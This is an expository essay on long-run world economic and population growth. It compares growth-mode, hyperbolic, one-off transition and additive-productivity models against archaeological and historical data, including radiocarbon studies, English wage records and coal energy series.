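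There was still a speed-up, because 0.04% is about 130 times Hanson's average for the whole foraging era. The population also cannot have grown at that rate for very long. Projecting back at 0.04% from a billion people in 1800, Zahid and colleagues get only a handful of people 50,000 years ago, fewer than were really alive. So growth became much faster at some point, but most of the increase may have come before farming and from some other cause. That possibility is a problem for a theory that ties each growth rate to a way of producing.

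Zahid's result is weaker evidence against faster growth in the later farming era. The Wyoming and Colorado measurement ends around 4000 BC, and farming becomes dominant in Hanson's fitted model only around 4900 BC, so growth could have been 0.04% until then and 0.08% afterwards. The estimate for all of North America continues until about 800 years ago and shows no lasting change when farming arrives there, but its margin of error, 0.02% to 0.08%, is too wide to rule out a doubling.

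### Did farming raise the level or the rate?

Christiano doubts that radiocarbon can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. If farmers left twice as much datable rubbish per person as foragers, the radiocarbon curve would double during the shift to farming even if the population stayed the same. The measured growth rate becomes reliable again once habits settle, but we need the rate during the shift.

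Cemeteries provide a separate test, because growing populations have more children and so bury more of them. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found no sign of growth among the last European foragers. After farming arrived, the share of young skeletons rose for about 720 years, then stayed roughly level for nearly 1,000. The radiocarbon evidence in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* shows a similar pattern in the central Mediterranean, with a marked rise starting about 8,100 years ago and peaking 600 years later.

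These booms are consistent with Zahid's average. A population that doubles in 720 years and then stays level for 1,000 has grown by 0.04% a year over the whole period. If this was the pattern, farming raised the number of people the land could feed without permanently raising the growth rate, as expected in a Malthusian economy after a single improvement. A farming growth mode would require a steady supply of further improvements.

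Climate may explain why foragers kept pace with farmers. About 11,700 years ago, the sharp climate swings of the ice age subsided and the world became warmer and wetter, with more carbon dioxide in the air. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, farmers and foragers both slowly shifted to eating more plants, and the explosive potential of farming was hard to detect until several thousand years later. Australia had no farming revolution, but *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* links population growth there to abundant resources between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago.

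Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, report long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, regardless of how people got their food. In their model, a better climate and better technology can substitute for each other because both raise the number of people a region can support. They suggest that the arrival of farming may be one example of a general process in which new ways of getting food set off waves of population growth.

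If a better climate drove the foragers' growth, equal growth rates don't mean the two ways of life had equal prospects. Forager populations would have had to stop growing once the land stopped becoming more productive, whereas farmers could clear more fields and breed better crops. Comparing separate regions also leaves out the competition between farmers and foragers for land.

### The forager population paradox

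Living forager populations grow by 1% to 3% a year, far faster than 0.04%. At those rates, a band of 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years, which never happened. Anthropologists call this mismatch the forager population paradox.

UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* describes a study by Michael Gurven and Raziel Davison of what would have brought growth down to zero in ten populations of foragers and small-scale farmers. Lower fertility alone would require about three births per woman, but women in such societies usually have at least five. Higher mortality alone would require death rates above any on record. Catastrophes alone would have to strike the fastest-growing groups every couple of years. A combination of slightly fewer births, slightly more deaths and an occasional disaster is more plausible. As a rough illustration, a group that grows 1% a year for 50 years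 and then loses 38% of its people has grown by about 0.04% a year on average.

In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) argue that much of the contradiction comes from comparing different things. They generated artificial radiocarbon dates from a simulated population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years. The resulting curve missed the cycles and followed only the long-term average, which depended on how much food the environment produced. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show similar cycles, with growth of 1% to 3% a year interrupted by collapses, at least one during war and others during periods of hunger.

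The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the length of time it covers. Every row below except the last comes from the estimates that Tallavaara and Jørgensen collected.

| Foragers | Period covered | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ache, Paraguay | 40 years | 2% |
| Agta, Philippines | 15 years | 1.4% |
| Kuril Islands | 500 years | 0.2% |
| Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.04% |
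| Australia | 5,000 years | 0.04% |
| World, in Hanson's series | two million years | 0.0003% |

Hanson's 250-fold jump compares the last row with an average over several thousand years of farming. Some of the difference must come from the last row's longer period, which includes several ice ages and many crashes. Zahid and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using periods of similar length, and found almost no difference.

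Ratios between such small growth rates are sensitive to tiny differences in birth rates. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with the survival rates of modern foragers, growth of 0.04% a year requires 4.11 births per woman, while 0.08% requires 4.15. One extra child for every 25 women would therefore double the growth rate. No excavation could detect a difference that small, so their model supports Tallavaara and Jørgensen's caution about inferring birth rates from archaeological curves.

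### The industrial jump is on firmer ground

Uncertainty about world population shrinks quickly towards the present. In the Census Bureau's comparison of estimates, the highest is ten times the lowest for 10,000 BC and more than twice the lowest for AD 1. The highest exceeds the lowest by 38% for 1800 and by 14% for 1900.

The industrial speed-up is visible even with the least favourable population estimates. World population growth from the highest estimate for 1800 (1,125 million) to the lowest for 1900 (1,550 million) is 0.32% a year, about four times Hanson's farming rate. Output per person was also rising, so total output grew faster than this.

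The start of the speed-up is less clear. Garfinkel is confident that population grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but the figures for most of the world in those centuries are guesses. The spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas also boosted population, which makes it hard to separate an early industrial trend from a one-time increase in the food supply.

The industrial jump is better measured than the jump to farming, though we are surer that it happened than of its size. If the farming economy doubled every 790 to 2,040 years, as in the table for AD 1, and the industrial economy every 15 to 23 years, growth became about 35 to 135 times faster. We can't give a comparable range for the jump to farming. World population did grow much faster after the ice age than over the previous two million years, but the factor of 250 comes from a few guesses about prehistory,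 and the best archaeological evidence does not show that farming caused most of the speedup.

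## Did growth jump between modes or accelerate continuously?

Growth may have accelerated continuously rather than jumped between modes, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as two stretches of a single curve. The estimates for the years before 1500 are too poor to rule out either account, so the choice between them depends on theory and on data from the last five centuries.

### When a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity

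In the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), output grows at the rate s·y^B, so B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

To find the date at which output becomes infinite, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate. With y₀ as output at the start, this gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

As output grows, the left side shrinks, and it reaches zero when output is infinite. That happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). The initial growth rate, g, equals s·y₀^B, so the time until output becomes infinite is 1/(B·g).

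With B = 0.55 and today's growth of about 3.1% a year, the model's growth rate becomes infinite in 59 years. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) points out that any B above zero, however small, makes this happen at a finite date. At B = 0.01, it would take about 3,200 years.

The date comes closer only if growth speeds up. If an economy keeps growing at 3.1%, the formula always puts infinity 59 years away.

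### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied this equation to world population in *Doomsday* and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population is better at keeping itself alive. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best-fitting B was about 1.

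The paper warned that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe in a literal infinity, and the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests a joke.

With B = 1, population is a constant divided by the number of years left. The formula gave 2.7 billion people for 1960, which makes the constant about 180 billion. The real figures up to 1999 in this table come from Johansen and Sornette.

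| Year | World population | Doomsday curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.4 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1999 | 6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | just over 8 billion | over 200 billion |

For three decades the real population was above the curve. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 piece in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the departure from the curve to around 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?*, which refits the equation, dates it to around 2000.

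The growth rate had diverged from the curve about twenty years earlier. The curve implied that population growth would rise from 1.7% a year in the late 1960s to 2.2% around 1980. Actual growth was 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974 but slowed to 1.7% between 1974 and 1987. Population stayed above the curve for so long only because it had started above it.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven the boom by keeping more children alive. As mortality fell, parents chose smaller families, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now about half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

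The curve matched two thousand years of estimates and, in the 1970s and 1980s, was more accurate than many demographers' projections. It failed when the link between prosperity and births broke, which no one could have predicted from the earlier data. A curve for output could fail in the same way.

### The ideas feedback loop

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper proposed a theory of this kind of growth, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A better plough design, unlike a single plough, can raise harvests on every farm at once.

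In a Malthusian economy with a fixed amount of land, the population L settles at a level proportional to technology A. If everyone has the same small chance of making a discovery, and each discovery improves technology by the same percentage, then technology and population both grow at a percentage rate proportional to L. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, close to von Foerster's value. Kremer's estimate of B, from population data up to 1960, was 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11.

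Discoveries may also get harder as technology advances. If the yearly improvement in technology is c·A^φ·L, the same reasoning gives B = φ. The loop then accelerates growth only if φ is above zero, and at φ = 0 growth is exponential.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is good evidence that larger populations innovate more, although larger regions also have more plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison does little to show whether the resulting growth was smooth.

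More output no longer leads to more births, but it can still pay for more research. In an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skills. Each generation, every one of these grows by the number of units of output the economy produces. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The table extends the example by one generation and adds a column for an economy whose technology never improves.

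| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Growth | Output with fixed technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold | 8 |

Standard growth theory avoids this explosion by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology improves at a constant rate that does not depend on the economy, and output per person eventually grows steadily. Roodman shows that if every input, including technology and population, depends on output, the economy almost never grows steadily and instead either shrinks towards nothing or explodes.

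The increasing difficulty of research does not easily prevent this. In Roodman's example, constant output remains unstable unless each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research spending by a factor of more than 500. A pessimistic reading of American data since 1930 gives a factor of eight. But the result also requires labour to respond to output, and the falling birth rate suggests that it no longer does.

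In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel criticises Kremer's model on other grounds. One way of estimating a key parameter no longer gives hyperbolic growth when more recent data are used. The model also probably exaggerates how much premodern growth came from innovation, since farmers increased output by clearing land and spreading existing crops as well.

### Roodman's curve with random shocks

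Plagues, wars and lucky inventions make real economies deviate from any smooth curve. Roodman therefore added a random term, so that the growth rate is roughly s·y^B + δ + noise, where δ mainly reflects productive resources wearing out. A shock in one century changes the size of the economy, and so its growth in all later centuries. The model doesn't force growth to accelerate, because the estimate of B could have been zero or negative.

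Using GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts it eleven standard errors above zero. He also simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and most of the real observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from 2019 instead, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, and the chance that output never does is about 1 in 10^69.

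That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right and stays right. The match with the 40th to 60th percentiles is weaker support than it seems, because Roodman fitted the model to the same data and the simulated histories vary enormously. Among the twenty that Open Philanthropy published, one economy explodes by 3000 BC and others have not exploded by AD 5000.

A stricter test is to fit the model only to earlier data and predict the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. Growth was therefore faster than the model predicted during industrialisation and has been slower than it predicted recently, whereas high and low results would be scattered at random if the model were right.

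The predicted explosion date also depends on the data used. Roodman's median is 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. With De Long's output series up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed. If output were on course to become infinite in 2047, the world economy should have been growing by roughly 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, but growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

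This model's results change only modestly if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. When Roodman scaled the early figures up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 and the median date between 2043 and 2050. The test does not cover an error in a single figure, such as the one for AD 1, which can create or remove an acceleration halfway through the series.

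### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. A formula that gives an impossible answer has usually left out something that becomes important only as the economy approaches the impossible point. Johansen and Sornette, who estimated that the singularity would fall in 2052 ± 10, similarly treat it as a warning of an abrupt change in how the system behaves.

In the model, every improvement affects the whole world at once, whereas new technology actually takes time to spread. Allowing for this delay keeps output from becoming infinite, but it could still become enormous. The model also keeps investment rates fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour in an economy that doubled every year.

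Depleting natural resources could reverse growth as well as change its speed. Roodman simulated an economy with a stock of resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. Growth accelerates explosively, much as in the other models, but the boom then exhausts the resources, and output falls to almost nothing without ever reaching infinity.

Roodman concluded for Open Philanthropy that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable. It might boom, crash or do one after the other, so forecasters should allow for a wider range of futures than steady growth implies. This is a reasonable lesson from the model, and a much weaker claim than predicting a date. It still depends on the feedback loop staying intact, and the loop for population broke without a boom or a crash.

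### Garfinkel and Christiano on the Industrial Revolution

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel compares the hyperbolic curve with a simpler alternative than Hanson's sequence of modes. In this alternative, the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition that raised the growth rate over a few centuries and did not continue any older trend. Christiano replied in the comments that continuous but noisy acceleration is the better default.

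Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed first about whether growth was already accelerating before industry. Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Christiano preferred to compare long periods. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise, far more than actually occurred. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold rise, which is close to the actual one if the higher estimates for AD 1 are right. The early population data are too uncertain to settle the disagreement.

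Christiano also argued that continuous acceleration needs fewer parameters, so we should believe it unless a more complicated model fits much better. This is a fair objection to Hanson, whose models have eight parameters compared with Roodman's four. It is a weaker objection to Garfinkel. A single transition needs five parameters: the growth rate before, the growth rate after, a date, a duration and noise. A farming transition would add three more, but Garfinkel's argument does not require one.

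The period after 1500 has the best data, and Christiano noted that three exponentials fit it very poorly and that growth clearly accelerated. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would look the same, especially since it reached different countries at different times.

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen 2016) makes the boldest case for a single curve. If output follows a hyperbola with B = 1, one divided by output falls in a straight line over time. Nielsen finds such a line for GWP from AD 1000 to 1955. Extended forward, it would reach zero in 1972, when output would be infinite. Nielsen concludes that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth.

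That conclusion depends on the method. Dividing one by output squeezes the large modern figures together near zero, where even big errors are hard to see. Nielsen's curve rises 2.6-fold between 1820 and 1913, but output rose almost fourfold in the Maddison data it is meant to fit. Roodman's model also underestimates growth in this period. Nielsen also finds that the world economy left the curve around 1955 and has since grown roughly exponentially.

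Growth was faster than a smooth curve predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower than it predicts since 1960, as we would expect if a transition had ended. The data after 1500 therefore favour Garfinkel's view more than Christiano allows, although Christiano did count the recent slowdown as evidence against continuous acceleration. However, an economy with noisy, continuously accelerating growth could also produce this pattern by chance, and there has been only one Industrial Revolution to examine.

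Radiocarbon studies of early farming often show sudden population growth, but at a different date in each region. Christiano interpreted these as random bursts in an accelerating process. Garfinkel pointed out that the studies usually link the bursts to the start of intensive agriculture, which began at different times in different places. This would be a good answer if archaeologists dated intensive agriculture independently of the population growth, but Garfinkel wasn't sure that they do.

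Their last disagreement was about causes. Garfinkel listed differences between industrial and farming economies, including energy sources, transport, education, finance and organised research. Christiano objected that the longer the list, the smoother growth should be, unless all these things changed together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, perhaps in a chain reaction, but admitted that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why.

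Modern countries show that jumps are possible. China's productivity went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980, with no comparable jump in its population. But China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, an option the leading economies of 1800 did not have.

By the end, the two held similar views. Garfinkel considered both accounts about equally plausible. Christiano didn't trust the dates from Roodman's model and summed up the historical case for a new acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

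### Productivity that grows by equal steps

Both sides of that dispute assume that growth within an era is at least exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity grows more slowly than that, gaining about the same absolute amount every year.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has since gained about 0.025 a year. That gain amounted to 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this account, the productivity slowdown occurs only because a constant gain is being divided by a larger total.

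To test this, Jones and colleagues made ten-year forecasts from each year's data with two models, an additive one that assumes constant gains and an exponential one that assumes constant percentage growth, and compared both with what happened. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% chance of being right. The evidence was inconclusive until the late 1960s, but by 2022 the additive model had almost all the probability. Its typical error was 0.26, against 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1. It also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries.

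The yearly gain changed once, around 1930, when it rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 on that scale as electricity and the internal combustion engine came into wide use. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) extends the series back to 1550 and adds breaks at about 1650 and 1830. The growth rates in this table follow from Philippon's yearly gains, with TFP in 1930 set at 1.

| Period | Gain per year | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
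|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | about 0 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

This looks more like a sequence of modes than a hyperbola, except that growth slows within each period instead of staying constant. From the second row to the last, the gains increase about fortyfold, while TFP at the start of the period only triples. Productivity has therefore grown faster than exponentially over four centuries, and all of the acceleration comes from the breaks between periods.

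The early breaks are much less certain than the one around 1930. There are no TFP figures before 1890, so Philippon estimates them from British income per person, without data on working hours. Philippon also chooses the break dates partly to match economic history. The series switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, the date of the largest break. In the American data alone, the yearly gain rises by a factor of about three and a half, rather than nine.

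TFP growth is also only one source of output growth. As productivity rises, firms invest in more capital, so output per hour grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP. Population growth raises total output further, and poorer countries can grow faster by catching up. Additive TFP growth in the leading countries is therefore compatible with decades of roughly exponential growth in GWP. It is harder to reconcile with Roodman's model, in which technology should be accelerating along with everything else.

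### The last century and the next

American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and that rate has changed little over the long term. World output growth sped up until the middle of the twentieth century and has since held roughly constant or slowed slightly.

| Model | Explanation of recent near-constant growth | Next century if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modes (Hanson) | Industry has a fixed growth rate, and the world is at or near it | Steady growth until a much faster mode takes over |
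| Continuous acceleration (Roodman) | A pause, due to chance or to something the model omits | Growth rises without limit within decades, or the economy crashes |
| One-off transition (Garfinkel) | The normal state after industrialisation | No strong reason from history to expect another speed-up |
| Additive productivity (Jones and colleagues) | Capital, population and catch-up growth hide a slowdown | Growth falls towards zero unless a new break raises the yearly gain |

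The recent past is the period that continuous acceleration fits least well. With B = 0.55, each doubling of GWP should take about two-thirds as long as the one before. GWP doubled about every 18 years in the second half of the twentieth century, so the next two doublings should have taken roughly 12 and 8 years. The next one took 19, and at current rates the one after that will take 20 to 23. Earlier slowdowns did end in bursts of innovation, as Open Philanthropy's essay notes, but that doesn't show when this one will end.

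The additive model fits the productivity record best and forecasts the slowest growth. If TFP in the leading economies keeps rising by the same amount each year as it has since 1930, TFP growth will fall from 0.9% in 2020 to about 0.5% in 2100, and growth in output per hour will fall from 1.3% to under 0.8%. With a shrinking population, total output would grow even more slowly. But the model would have given equally gloomy forecasts in 1829 and 1929, because it cannot predict breaks in the trend.

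The evidence since 1500 better fits one long acceleration that has levelled off than a curve still heading for infinity. This makes Roodman's date a poor forecast, but it doesn't rule out another acceleration. Falling birth rates broke the link by which more output produced many more people to work on new ideas. If something restored that link, the ideas feedback loop could speed up again.

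## How did farming and industry raise the growth rate of the whole economy?

An economy's growth rate can rise because a small part of the economy grows quickly for long enough to become most of the total. Farming began with a few people raising crops among many foragers, and industry began thousands of years later with a few mines and workshops in a farming economy.

### How a small sector comes to set the total rate

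Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of output and the rest of the economy hardly grows. The rest starts out 999 times as large, so the new sector needs about ten doublings (a factor of 1,024) to catch up, whether each doubling takes 900 years or 15.

In the next table, the new sector doubles every 15 years and the rest of the economy every 900.

| Year | New sector's share of output | Growth of total output per year |
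|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 48% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 90% | 4.2% |
| 250 | 99% | 4.7% |

Each sector grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of the whole economy rises because the faster-growing sector makes up an increasing share of it. For the first 50 years, the increase is far too small to detect in any premodern data.

Most fast-growing sectors never raise the growth rate of the whole economy, because they depend on the slower economy around them. Makers of a new kind of clock can double their sales every few years while few households own one. Once most households do, sales depend on the number of households and their incomes, which grow at the old rate. The clockmakers also have to hire workers and buy brass from other sectors, and both become more expensive as demand for them rises.

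A sector can keep up its growth rate only if its own growth supplies most of what it needs. Farmers fed children who became farmers, and took over land that foragers had used. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, the coal was used to smelt iron, and the iron went into more engines.

### Why the faster mode was not available earlier

Hanson suggested that growth could speed up only once an economy reached certain thresholds of size, density or technology. This would explain why faster growth did not start thousands of years sooner. For example, a specialised toolmaker needs enough customers nearby, and a steam engine needs accurately made metal parts.

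In Hanson's alternative, a larger economy has more chances to discover the new mode, so luck affects the date. Suppose the chance of discovery in any year is k·y, where y is output, and output grows at the rate s. If the economy started out small, the probability that the new mode is still undiscovered when output reaches y is about e^(−k·y/s). The average output at discovery is then s/k, and there is an 80% chance that output at discovery is between 0.11 and 2.3 times that average. This 22-fold range is between four and five doublings, which take about 4,000 years in a farming economy. The size of the economy at the transition is therefore easier to predict than the date.

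A faster-growing economy spends fewer years at each size, so it should be larger when the next mode begins. If farming and industry were equally hard to discover (the same k), an economy that grew 250 times faster would be about 250 times larger at the next transition. In Hanson's fitted model, farming raised output about 190-fold. The two figures are fairly close, but this is a single comparison, and there is no obvious reason why industry should have been exactly as hard to discover as farming.

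### How farmers replaced foragers

In many regions, farming arrived with migrants, so archaeologists can follow a new sector as it takes over. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled this process in eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. They adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. With H foragers and F farmers, the equations are:

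dH/dt = g_H·H·(1 − H/K_H) − d_H·H·F

dF/dt = g_F·F·(1 − F/K_F) + η·d_H·H·F − d_F·H·F

The first term in each line is the group's growth, which slows as its population approaches K, the number of people its way of life can support. The farmers' growth rate g_F includes immigration. The terms with d are losses from contact between the groups, through violence, disease, damaged hunting grounds or people moving away. A share η of the foragers lost in this way become farmers.

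The researchers simulated many combinations of these values, generated artificial radiocarbon dates from each, and kept the combinations that best matched the real dates.

| Region | Farmers per forager at the start | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 0.13 | 175 years | 341 years |
| Denmark | 0.14 | 458 years | 735 years |
| Kyushu | 0.14 | 417 years | 523 years |

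They also explored the model without fitting it to any region. When it began with one farmer for every ten foragers, farmers came to outnumber foragers within 400 years in most cases. Two of the three real regions took slightly longer.

At a ratio of 0.14, farmers need fewer than three doublings to match the foragers in number. At 2% growth a year, this would take about a century if the number of foragers stayed the same and nothing slowed the farmers' growth. The fitted times are longer, partly because contact between the groups killed farmers as well as foragers. Foragers survived longest in Denmark, where some remained at the end of the study period in more than half of the accepted simulations.

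These estimates come from only 58 to 102 radiocarbon dates per region. The plausible range for the starting ratio begins at 0.1 in all three regions, which is probably the lowest value the researchers allowed, so the first farmers may have been scarcer than the table suggests. For these regions, the researchers also considered only outcomes in which farmers survive in the long run. The study therefore shows how fast farming could take over but provides little evidence about why it usually did.

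Farming was already large elsewhere, so farmers didn't start from 0.1% in these places. In Iberia and Denmark, the farmers' fitted growth was probably too fast to come from births alone. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that continued immigration most likely played a key role.

### Fast local growth and a 900-year doubling time

A population that grows 2% a year doubles every 35 years, but the farming world as a whole took about 900 years to double because local growth stopped once the land was full.

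Suppose a valley can feed ten times as many farmers as foragers. Its population would take 116 years to grow tenfold at 2% a year, and about 3,000 years at the world average of one doubling every 900 years. The valley could therefore match the world average by growing at 2% a year for little more than a century and then staying level for almost 2,900 years. The same average would also result if, at any given moment, about 4% of the world's people lived in regions growing at 2% a year and the population elsewhere stayed level.

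Farming families could always multiply much faster than the food supply allowed, so the doubling time of 900 years mostly reflects how quickly farmers found new land, better crops and better methods. The sector in the first table, by contrast, keeps growing at its own rate without meeting any limit.

### When English productivity began to grow

For industry, there are written records of wages, rents and population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, used them to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their starting point is a simple relation between wages and population:

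W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A productivity, Z the fixed amount of land and L the number of workers. The power α measures how much output depends on land, and so how far wages fall when more people share it. Economists can estimate α from the Black Death, because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, England had almost the same population and the same wages as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

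Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero until 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The last figure is surprisingly low for the Industrial Revolution because their full model allows the importance of land in production, measured by α, to change. They find that α fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. If they hold α fixed, the estimate for the nineteenth century rises to 16% per decade. About two-thirds of what looks like faster technical progress was therefore a decline in how much production depended on land.

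The date of 1600 counts against a popular explanation that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and property rights. Printing, wider literacy, foreign trade and the decline of feudalism came early enough to be possible causes. The date can be disputed, because an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the difference between Clark's results and theirs to an error in the best-known version of his series, and their own result hardly changes with other wage and population data.

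### Production without land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe the Industrial Revolution as a switch between two ways of making the same good. The "Malthus" technology needs land, labour and capital, like a family farm. The "Solow" technology needs only labour and capital, like a factory. Productivity improves at a constant rate in both.

At first, a factory would be too unproductive to pay the going wage and return on capital. In a Malthusian economy that wage stays the same, so as factory productivity rises, it must eventually reach the level needed to pay both. If it began at a tenth of that level and grew by 0.5% a year, factories would become profitable after about 460 years. Labour and capital would then move into them, and income per person would start to rise, even though nothing unusual had happened that year.

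As the theory predicts, land became less important. The value of American farmland fell from 88% of yearly GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. The theory is weaker on where improvements in technology come from. *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) objects that technology "just happens" in this model. Factory methods improve for centuries before anyone runs a factory, and the switch to industry is inevitable only because of this improvement.

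Coal is the most concrete reason why production came to need less land. Nearly all energy once took up land, because horses need pasture, workers need grain and firewood needs forest. The growth rates below are based on the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

| Period | Coal's share of energy at the start | Growth of coal per year | Growth of other energy per year | Growth of all energy per year |
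|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 11% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1700–1750 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1750–1800 | 61% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1800–1850 | 79% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

By the nineteenth century, total energy use was growing almost as fast as coal use, much as the growth of total output approaches that of the new sector in the first table. That sector grows at a constant rate, but coal's growth rate fell after 1700 and then nearly tripled by the early nineteenth century, as steam engines made coal a source of motion as well as heat. Wind power grew 3% a year between 1750 and 1800, faster than coal, but then slowed to 1.3% and still supplied only about 1% of energy in 1850.

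The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that coal and imports from the Americas relieved Britain's shortage of land. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021) turns this argument into a model and concludes that the relief had to be sudden. If it had come gradually, the population would have grown along with it, and the extra people would all have had to farm to feed themselves.

The English evidence fits this condition poorly. Coal use had already risen 20-fold between 1560 and 1750. Population also responded to income much too slowly to cancel a gradual improvement. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses.

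Slow population growth also explains how a preindustrial country could be fairly rich for centuries without escaping Malthusian limits. In the version of their model that allows for changes in working days, productivity growth of 6% per decade eventually raises wages fourfold if production depends on land as much as it did before industrialization, and 19-fold if it depends on land only as much as it did in 1860. Modest productivity growth could therefore raise wages much more once coal had replaced pasture and forest.

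### Schooling and science

A theory based on land explains why progress began to raise incomes, but it does not explain the progress itself. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, try to explain both. In their model, a larger population produces new technology faster. When technology changes quickly, children can no longer learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling becomes more valuable. Educated children then improve technology further.

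For thousands of years, the population is too small to start this process. Technology improves so slowly that parents gain nothing by educating their children, and every improvement only increases the population. Eventually the population is large enough to make schooling worthwhile, and the old equilibrium disappears. As in Hanson's account, the change happens at a threshold of size, but here the return to schooling determines where that threshold lies.

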